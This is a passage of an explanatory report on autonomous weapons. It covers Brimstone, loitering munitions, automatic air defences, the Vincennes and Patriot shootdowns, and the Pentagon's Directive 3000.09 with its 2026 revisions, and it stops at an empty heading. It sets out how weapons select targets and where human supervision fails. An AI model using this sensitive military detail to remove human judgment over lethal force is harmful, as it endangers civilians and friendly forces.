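Britain modified an existing missile, Brimstone, so that a person could choose its target. According to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, designers conceived the missile during the Cold War as a fire-and-forget weapon against armoured formations. A crew would fire it towards a mass of enemy tanks, and its radar would find the vehicles. CSIS dates its entry into service to March 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents. FlightGlobal reports that its radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode posed a challenge for military planners from the start.

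Defense Media Network reports that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar, and that the rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact. The Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser seeker in 2007, and the modified missiles entered service the following year. A person keeps a laser spot on one vehicle, and the missile flies to it.

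Brimstone still has its original fire-and-forget mode. MBDA's *BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists three settings: laser alone, for stationary targets that show up poorly on radar; laser and radar together, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings; and fire-and-forget, for several targets at once. The same type of missile can therefore fall into different categories from one launch to the next, depending on the setting and on what the crew knows when it fires.

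Fire-and-forget makes more sense against the tank formations Brimstone was built to attack. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air power analyst Justin Bronk calls Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine up to that point. He says the first version, which experts believe Britain supplied, can search a grid its operators assign and destroy the tanks it finds there. His description of what the missile can do does not establish which targets Ukrainian crews had already identified when they fired.

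### The case for deciding before launch

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive in 2023, thinks that talk of a person "in the loop" has misled people about ordinary weapons, because it implies continuous oversight that existing weapons do not have (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). He asks instead for an accountable person to make an informed decision before force is used. In one of his examples, a commander authorises an attack and a pilot fires a missile that uses computer vision to find an enemy aircraft. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but the same is true of some radar-guided missiles already in service. Horowitz argues that the human role is the same in both cases and that the new missile differs only in having a more advanced seeker.

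He extends the argument to an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The aircraft might fire several missiles during the mission without further human approval. In his view, the commander who authorised the mission has still exercised judgment and remains responsible for the results.

The need for such weapons comes largely from jamming. American planners expect a war in the Pacific to disrupt communications, and a weapon that must wait for approval is useless once the enemy cuts the link. There can also be too little time for a person to supervise. The CBU-105, an American anti-tank weapon, glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. Each skeet has a few seconds to find a vehicle with its laser and infrared sensors. Work calculates that a force would need 40 operators to approve every shot.

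Work also warns that a rule requiring live supervision could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which nobody controls after release either. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim point, so the air force sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time. A weapon that searches a small area and attacks only tanks could do far less harm to civilians than a barrage across the same ground.

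For both writers, an order to launch is not enough by itself. Work wants anyone who authorises an attack to know how the weapon should perform, what it is being sent against and whether civilians are in the area. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz considers autonomous weapons easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner". He can more easily imagine a weapon that accurately attacks ships or aircraft than one that judges whether a person is a combatant, and he expects that an autonomous tank would need a lot of human oversight.

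With those conditions, the argument is persuasive for a deep-water minefield or a patch of sky that holds only military aircraft. It weakens as the area contains more things the commander does not know about, which is also the basis of the ICRC's objection to unpredictable weapons. The comparison with wartime bombing helps less than it seems to, because it measures how close a weapon lands to its aim point, and a search weapon has no aim point until it selects a target. Its typical error is misidentification. Work notes that mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes. A machine might do better, but someone would have to show this for each weapon in each kind of place.

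The combat record also provides limited evidence about search weapons. Work writes that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades, but most of that record comes from homing weapons and air defences. Of the two bounded search weapons he describes, the Navy never fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat and LOCAAS never entered service. He reasonably takes the fate of LOCAAS as a sign that the Pentagon is careful. It also means that the Pentagon decided judgment before launch was not enough for a weapon that hunted vehicles on land.

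### The formation that scatters

The hardest cases begin with a target that a person selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive.

The CBU-105 divides the choice between person and machine in the same way as the swarm, but with less delay. A skeet chooses the individual tank, but the Department of Defense classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. The weapon works best against vehicles within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, and its skeets search for only seconds, so the tanks have no time to leave. In the 20 minutes before the swarm is launched, a tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cover ten kilometres. By then the formation's tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres,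 roughly twice the size of the LOCAAS kill box, and the circle keeps growing while the drones fly.

If the drones search that whole circle, they are acting as a search weapon under an approval given for a single formation. They may be unable to tell the original tanks from others of the same model. Some tanks may have stopped in a village, where the harm to civilians would be quite different from what the commander considered. Just Security says the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and finds it unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

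The directive requires a weapon to keep to the time and area the commander intended, but this rule does not help if the commander never considered how far the drones might search. The drones could be programmed to break off if the formation is not at the expected location, but the enemy could then defeat the attack by dispersing. The commander could instead approve a search for any tank of that type within ten kilometres until a fixed time. That would describe the mission accurately, but it would make the swarm an autonomous weapon under the directive, and the commander would need to know a great deal about 314 square kilometres of countryside.

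### Libya, Russia and Ukraine

Public claims that an autonomous weapon has already been used in war often confuse what a weapon can do with what it did. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone was acting fully autonomously. STM disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

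The missing data connection does not show whether the drone selected its own targets, since a fire-and-forget missile also works without one after a person has chosen its target. That depends on whether an operator had picked out a particular convoy before contact ended or had sent the drone to look for one. The use of the Kargu-2 in Libya is therefore much better established than the claim that it selected its own targets there.

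Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, in February 2025. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator, including where jamming blocks radio control. Ukrainian intelligence has good reason to study the weapon closely, but Ukraine is also a party to the war. The main evidence is about the V2U's capabilities, and a description of its sensors and software does not show that it selected the target in any particular attack.

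More is known about who chose the targets in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, the quadcopter drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact, but operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. By that account, the drones as the Ukrainians used them were semi-autonomous under the American definition, which covers weapons that guide themselves after a person has chosen the target.

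A mid-2026 Just Security article reports that in the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of a weapon. This does not show that a weapon selected its own target. According to the article, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. Some projects in development may produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

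## The person watches and can stop it: automatic air and missile defence

A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. If its gun can hit missiles only within two kilometres, it has under seven seconds to stop one travelling at 300 metres a second, and several may arrive together. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, navies worried that their crews could not react fast enough.

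Navies and armies now rely on defences in which a computer can select targets and fire. As with a search weapon, nobody chooses the individual target, but these systems wait for a threat to approach, and a person supervises them. Supporters argue that people exercise judgment when they switch the system on and decide what it may fire at, and that they can still stop it. Waiting for a person to approve every shot could get everyone on a ship killed.

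### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Most air defence systems have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at anything that falls within limits people have set. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 such systems and looks closely at what their operators do.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service on American warships in 1980, is the last line of defence. In automatic mode it can detect a target and fire without human action. According to Bode and Watts, several comparable short-range systems engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. To prevent a mistaken shot, a sailor would have to notice the target, recognise the error and act within that time. In practice the sailor has more control over when to switch the gun to automatic and when to stop it once it is firing.

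Aegis connects the radar of an American cruiser or destroyer to long-range missiles. *Army of None* describes four settings. In the first three, the computer does progressively more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at anything that meets criteria the crew entered beforehand. The crew can turn a key to block further launches.

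Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, or put the launchers on standby so that the computer has nothing to fire. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, complains that automatic mode otherwise gives operators few points at which they can influence what the system does.

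Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step.

### The American exemption

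The Department of Defense's 2023 directive makes defences of this kind easier to field. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets and provide local defence by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defenders can handle at once.

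Supervision mainly protects against repeated errors, and it must still work if the weapon malfunctions. An operator who shuts down a gun after one mistaken burst prevents the next one, but is too late if the first burst hit an airliner.

The condition that targets be materiel bars the machine from searching for people, but the machine can still fire on an aircraft with a crew, because the aircraft is equipment.

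Local defence limits the weapon to protecting a particular ship, vehicle or base with people in it. The crew can learn what traffic is normal nearby, and an object flying straight at a base gives some evidence of hostile intent, unlike a parked lorry. "Local" refers to what the weapon defends, but the launcher may be elsewhere on the network.

The last condition, that the attack must be time-critical or saturating, limits automatic fire to cases where waiting for a person could be fatal, so forces may not hand over the decision merely for convenience.

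A separate clause exempts systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. These systems must still be supervised and may target only materiel, but the clause does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. The usual argument for firing without approval is weaker here, because no crew will die if the defence waits.

Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and officials must record why each one qualifies. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon outside the conditions of its exemption. Having a semi-automatic mode is not enough to exempt a weapon, because the directive treats a system with both semi-automatic and autonomous modes as autonomous.

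### A sentry gun for people

South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, would not meet the materiel condition, because it looks for people. Accounts differ on whether it can fire at them automatically. According to *Army of None*, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that the gun had an automatic option, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a person should make the final decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the gun could not fire automatically. Even if the option exists, South Korean soldiers may never have used it.

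Lack of time is a poor reason for automatic fire against a lone intruder. Someone walking from a kilometre away takes more than ten minutes to arrive, which is long enough for a soldier to look through the gun's camera. Unlike a missile, the intruder may also be defecting or trying to surrender. The case for automatic fire is stronger against a mass infantry assault, which could overwhelm the soldiers watching the screens, but an automatic mode built for that purpose would also be available when there is no assault.

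### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire, and all 290 people on board died.

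A person, rather than Aegis, decided to attack, so the case shows what can happen when people keep that decision. According to Bode and Watts, who draw partly on the Pentagon's inquiry, the aircraft seemed to the crew to be heading straight for the ship at about 450 knots. It did not answer repeated warnings, probably because its pilots were not listening to those channels. Rogers also heard that it was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's own system showed it climbing, and the officer responsible for air defence did not check.

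The computer may have contributed to that error. Aegis had labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft that really was descending.

The frigate USS Sides, which had no Aegis system, received the same radar data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Specialists on the Sides recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired.

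The inquiry found that Aegis had "performed as designed". Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgment, and the inquiry blamed their mistake on stress and the very short time available. Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocets and killed 37 sailors after the ship's captain chose not to engage it. The United States had then loosened its rules of engagement.

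The case does not support the view that a human decision is enough to prevent a disaster, because the crew were wrong about the altitude even though the display showed it correctly. It also does not show that automatic mode would have been safer, because the computer could not recognise an airliner and would have depended on the criteria the crew had given it. The Navy afterwards ran a seven-year research project and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

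### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

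The British inquiry blamed several failures. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on models from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. American investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

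The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, but it does not say which mode the system was in. It calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning only that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters. Bode and Watts write that American forces used Patriot in automatic mode in this war, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". If this battery was in automatic mode, it would have fired unless the crew used their minute to stop it.

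After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

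Central Command's findings give a somewhat different impression. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story, quotes a summary saying that the centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor and broke the procedures for readying the battery. That wording suggests the centre intended to fire. If Hawley is right, however, an officer gave the order that caused the launch without deciding to shoot at anything.

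An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The pilot's father said the missiles reached the jet in less than ten seconds, so the officer would have had to discover two mistakes in that time: that his order had fired the missiles and that the target was friendly.

### Whether training is enough

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has gradually weakened the norm of human control, meaning the shared sense of how much control is appropriate. Such a norm can change through practice without any government announcing it. As designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling each engagement to monitoring the system. They may now have too little time to question the computer's output and too little knowledge of how it was produced. States still call this human control, and Bode and Watts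 worry that negotiators will accept the same limited supervision for other weapons.

An American law from 1987 forbids missile defences from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley thinks that in practice a "warm body" at the control station satisfies it. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around it and can question its choices.

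Their evidence is strongest for Patriot. They study disasters, which can show how supervision fails but not how often it works. People decided to fire on Flight 655, and they also think the Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was probably using manual mode. These two cases support a broader complaint about how people and complex machines work together, but they are weaker evidence about automatic firing. In response to what happened in 2003, the United States began to require specific approval from an Air Force authority before a Patriot engagement, although Hawley says this "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles because approval took too long.

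The alternative is to keep the automation and improve identification, information sharing and operator control. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistaken attacks. The board therefore recommended repairing the IFF system, sharing better information between units and giving operators more control. The British inquiry found that a working encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack, which supports the first recommendation.

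Training was another weakness. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that Army investigators criticised "rote drills" and that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. He also found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but this information did not reach operator training. Hawley proposed redesigning the operators' role and training them on confusing situations, so that soldiers would make the final decision to fire.

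These repairs are sensible and address specific causes of the shootdowns, but it is difficult to get forces to make them. Training exercises before 2003 had repeatedly shown that IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, without success. Bode and Watts report that later tests of better Patriot training did not go as planned and changed little.

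The same problem has recurred at sea. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed poor training between the ship and the rest of its group, among other human failings. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, which is longer than the crew of the Vincennes had to identify Flight 655.

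## American policy: human judgment, senior review and no ban

The United States applies one policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, to homing missiles, search weapons and automatic defences. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Most of the directive sets out which weapons need approval from senior officials, when the services must ask for it, and what the officials must check.

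Under the directive, a fully autonomous weapon for attack needs senior approval or a waiver, and nothing in the directive obliges officials to announce either. Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, nevertheless believe that it bans certain weapons, according to the law and security site Lawfare. An article in Just Security says it is natural to read the directive as meaning that American forces do not currently have permission to deploy a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but that reading goes further than the text supports.

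### A standard without a definition

American policy requires engineers to design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

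Judgment over the use of force is broader than judgment over each target, so a commander who launches a weapon that searches for targets may meet the standard without seeing what it attacks.

The United States deliberately left the phrase undefined. In a 2016 statement, as paraphrased by Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Just Security adds other factors, such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. A ship's gun with six seconds to stop a missile would be useless if a person had to approve every shot, but a rule loose enough for that gun would do little to protect villagers near a drone looking for lorries.

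The drawback is that an outsider can rarely show that a weapon falls short of the standard. What the standard requires in practice depends on the officials who apply it.

### The two reviews

Suppose a service wants a drone that hunts missile launchers in a kill box, as LOCAAS was meant to do. It can carry out laboratory work and field experiments without senior approval, because the directive does not cover what Horowitz called "S&T", or science and technology. The first review comes before "formal development", which starts in the largest programmes at Milestone B, when the department commits to full engineering work, and in others after a preliminary design review. The service may therefore have flown prototypes before any senior official has to consider the drone.

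Three officials must then approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They mainly examine designs and plans. The drone's design must leave room for human judgment as commanders plan and run a mission, and must keep to their limits on time and area. The officials also check that its targeting logic and planned use account for the risk to non-targets, such as civilian lorries. They need a test plan whose rigour matches the harm a mistake could do, a preliminary legal review and, if the drone uses AI, a plan to follow the department's ethical principles for AI.

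The second review comes before fielding, or making the weapon available for real operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The service must now give the three officials evidence that the controls, doctrine and training let people exercise judgment, and that it has completed realistic testing and the legal review. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Engineers must have shown they can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour, and someone must be watching for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

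None of these requirements sets a maximum error rate. The Department of Defense asks for an acceptable level of mistaken attacks, which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk. If the drone mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, the three officials have to decide whether that is good enough, and they ought to ask how many lorries will be in the box.

Approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the service substantially changes the drone's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, or expects substantially different enemy countermeasures, it needs a new review before development and another before fielding. A drone approved for use against launchers in open desert would probably need another review before it was used against supply lorries in farmland. When developers retrain the software often, people can disagree about which changes are substantial.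 Smaller changes still require testing.

The service can also avoid both reviews by fielding the drone only as a semi-autonomous weapon. It makes that classification itself and must record its reasons. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. The service that wants the weapon therefore has a large say in whether it is reviewed. One safeguard is that a weapon with even one autonomous mode counts as autonomous.

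In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. In 2012 the department barred waivers of the legal review, but it removed that bar in 2023. The change probably matters less than it seems, because a separate section orders the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not mention that section. A waiver would remove the senior officials' check that the legal review was complete.

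### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, munitions an operator guides by hand, or unarmed vehicles and aircraft. It also excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", such as software that attacks an enemy's network. Horowitz said that other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

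The last exclusion, which the department added in 2023, covers autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and it may be the most important. Suppose a program in a command post searches drone footage, picks out a launcher and recommends a strike, and an officer agrees and fires a missile at the launcher. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. If the department treats the program as separate from the missile, the program is not a weapon and neither would need senior review, even if the officer approved the recommendation within seconds and had no other information.

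### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Some of the 2023 changes went beyond the "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" that Horowitz described.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military officer who signs | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice chairman |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
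| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lose contact | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed craft | Needs senior review | Exempt if the targets are materiel |
| Changed version of an approved weapon | New testing | New testing, plus a new senior review if the change is substantial |
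| AI | No specific rules | Ethical principles and additional testing |

The limit on area and the list of changes that require a new review make the policy stricter, while the exemption for defending uncrewed craft makes it looser.

The effect of removing the rule on lost contact is harder to judge. The 2012 text, unlike the 2023 one, required engineers to design armed drones with semi-autonomous weapons so that they would not start choosing their own targets when the enemy jammed their radios. A drone built to do this would still need senior review, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the old rule specified what the drone must not do, whereas the 2023 definition depends on what its users intend. The difference would matter most if a drone could choose its own targets and its users merely promised to leave that ability switched off.

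Besides tidying the text, Horowitz wanted language that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand in the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). Three weeks after the release, Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

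Horowitz's remarks came before that criticism and do not answer it directly, but they show where the two sides differ. Both sides agree that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy. Officials see the directive as a way to make sure that someone senior examines a risky weapon before the department builds or fields it. The three reviewing officials can stop an unreliable weapon or send it back for more testing, but they are also free to approve a weapon that selects people to kill, so the review cannot satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never do that.

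### The 2026 order to rewrite it

The White House memorandum that ordered the update, signed on 5 June 2026, also requires a yearly review of the directive. The new text has to follow the rest of the memorandum, which sets terms for AI suppliers and calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. These aims can conflict over the two senior reviews, which delay a weapon's deployment. An official could see the reviews as an unnecessary barrier or as the means of ensuring that the weapon is controllable.

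The 90 days ended on 3 September. The department has published no update since then, so it is unclear whether it missed the deadline or has an unreleased version. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new guidance may never be public. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal warned that the executive branch can have directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress.

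A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, with six questions. Gallego worried that rushed changes would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces depend on other countries' bases and airspace and could lose access to them after an accident, so an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong people. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, whether it briefed allies when it moved autonomous weapons through their territory, and how it would prevent harm from targeting software's recommendations as well as from weapons.

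He wanted answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he had received none, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. That describes the directive poorly, because it sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The official may have meant that a person always authorises the mission, which is a weaker assurance.

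Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and that the 2023 version was meant to adapt to new technology. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, and the Pentagon's refusal to field LOCAAS supports his view. The Patriot shootdowns are evidence against it, since the Army kept using a system whose tests had already revealed the problem.

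The Pentagon has reportedly revised its targeting doctrine as well, but the available evidence is weak. It comes from Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding, in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* ("The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars", 2026). According to the article's summary, Bloomberg examined internal documents and found that the updated doctrine gives AI a more important role in future target selection. The headline goes further than the summary, since a more important role could mean anything from sorting images to starting an attack. Doctrine also cannot override the directive. But if the new role is to propose targets for a person to approve, the directive's senior reviews might not apply to the software at all.

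### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Lawmakers have tried to put some of the policy into law through the annual defense bill, which would prevent a defense secretary from unilaterally rewriting those parts. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would make the existing senior reviews a legal requirement.

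Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the draft defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must have "ultimate human responsibility". Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop them, and fall back on manual control if something failed. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

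NOTUS complains that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. The bill does explain what the machine must let an operator do, which is more than the directive's standard does, but an operator could have all these controls and still approve targets without thinking. The requirement to allow intervention might also be stricter than its sponsors intend. Under the directive, officials can approve a search weapon that no one can recall after launch. If the Senate's rule applied throughout a mission, it could prohibit such a weapon and remove much of the reason to use one where the enemy is jamming radios. If the rule required only a stop function, the weapon could comply even though nobody could reach it to use that function.

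Enforcing the rules would be difficult too. The committee gives the Pentagon's independent testing office the job of making sure weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft, by contrast, mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon, but it would have the department extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change". The extension could bring the program in the command post under the policy even though it does not fire anything.

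By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate bill had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text and could drop the Senate bill's rules in the process. By early December there was still no public decision on whether to keep them.

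### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules were under revision, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to use the weapons. He announced the plan in a speech at Quantico on 30 September 2026, and the command would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of task. Two months after the speech, the leaders of the planning effort issued an internal memo with deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

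The Senate committee had already proposed a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. It would train forces, write doctrine and send its units to fight under other commands. Hegseth's command may not take the same form.

Under the directive's 2023 text, combatant commanders are mainly users of weapons, and they must use each one as senior officials approved it. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command that the directive also lists among the bodies that design weapons and submit them for review. If Autonomous Warfare Command develops its own drones, it too would be both developer and user, and the rewritten directive would have to specify who checks the command's decision that a drone does not need senior review.

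## Meaningful human control and the treaty talks

Under American policy, senior officials may approve any type of autonomous weapon if they think it allows enough human judgment. Campaigners and many governments want a treaty to limit that discretion. It would require a person to have real control over each use of force, and would ban some weapons however well they perform in tests.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In April 2013 the group published a paper on British policy towards "killer robots". Ministers had promised that people would always control British weapons, and Article 36 asked them to explain what that control would involve and to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

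Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea for the group in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from two premises that they expect most people to accept. The first is that a machine should not use force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, with no idea what is happening, is not really in control, which is why the control must be "meaningful".

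### What control requires

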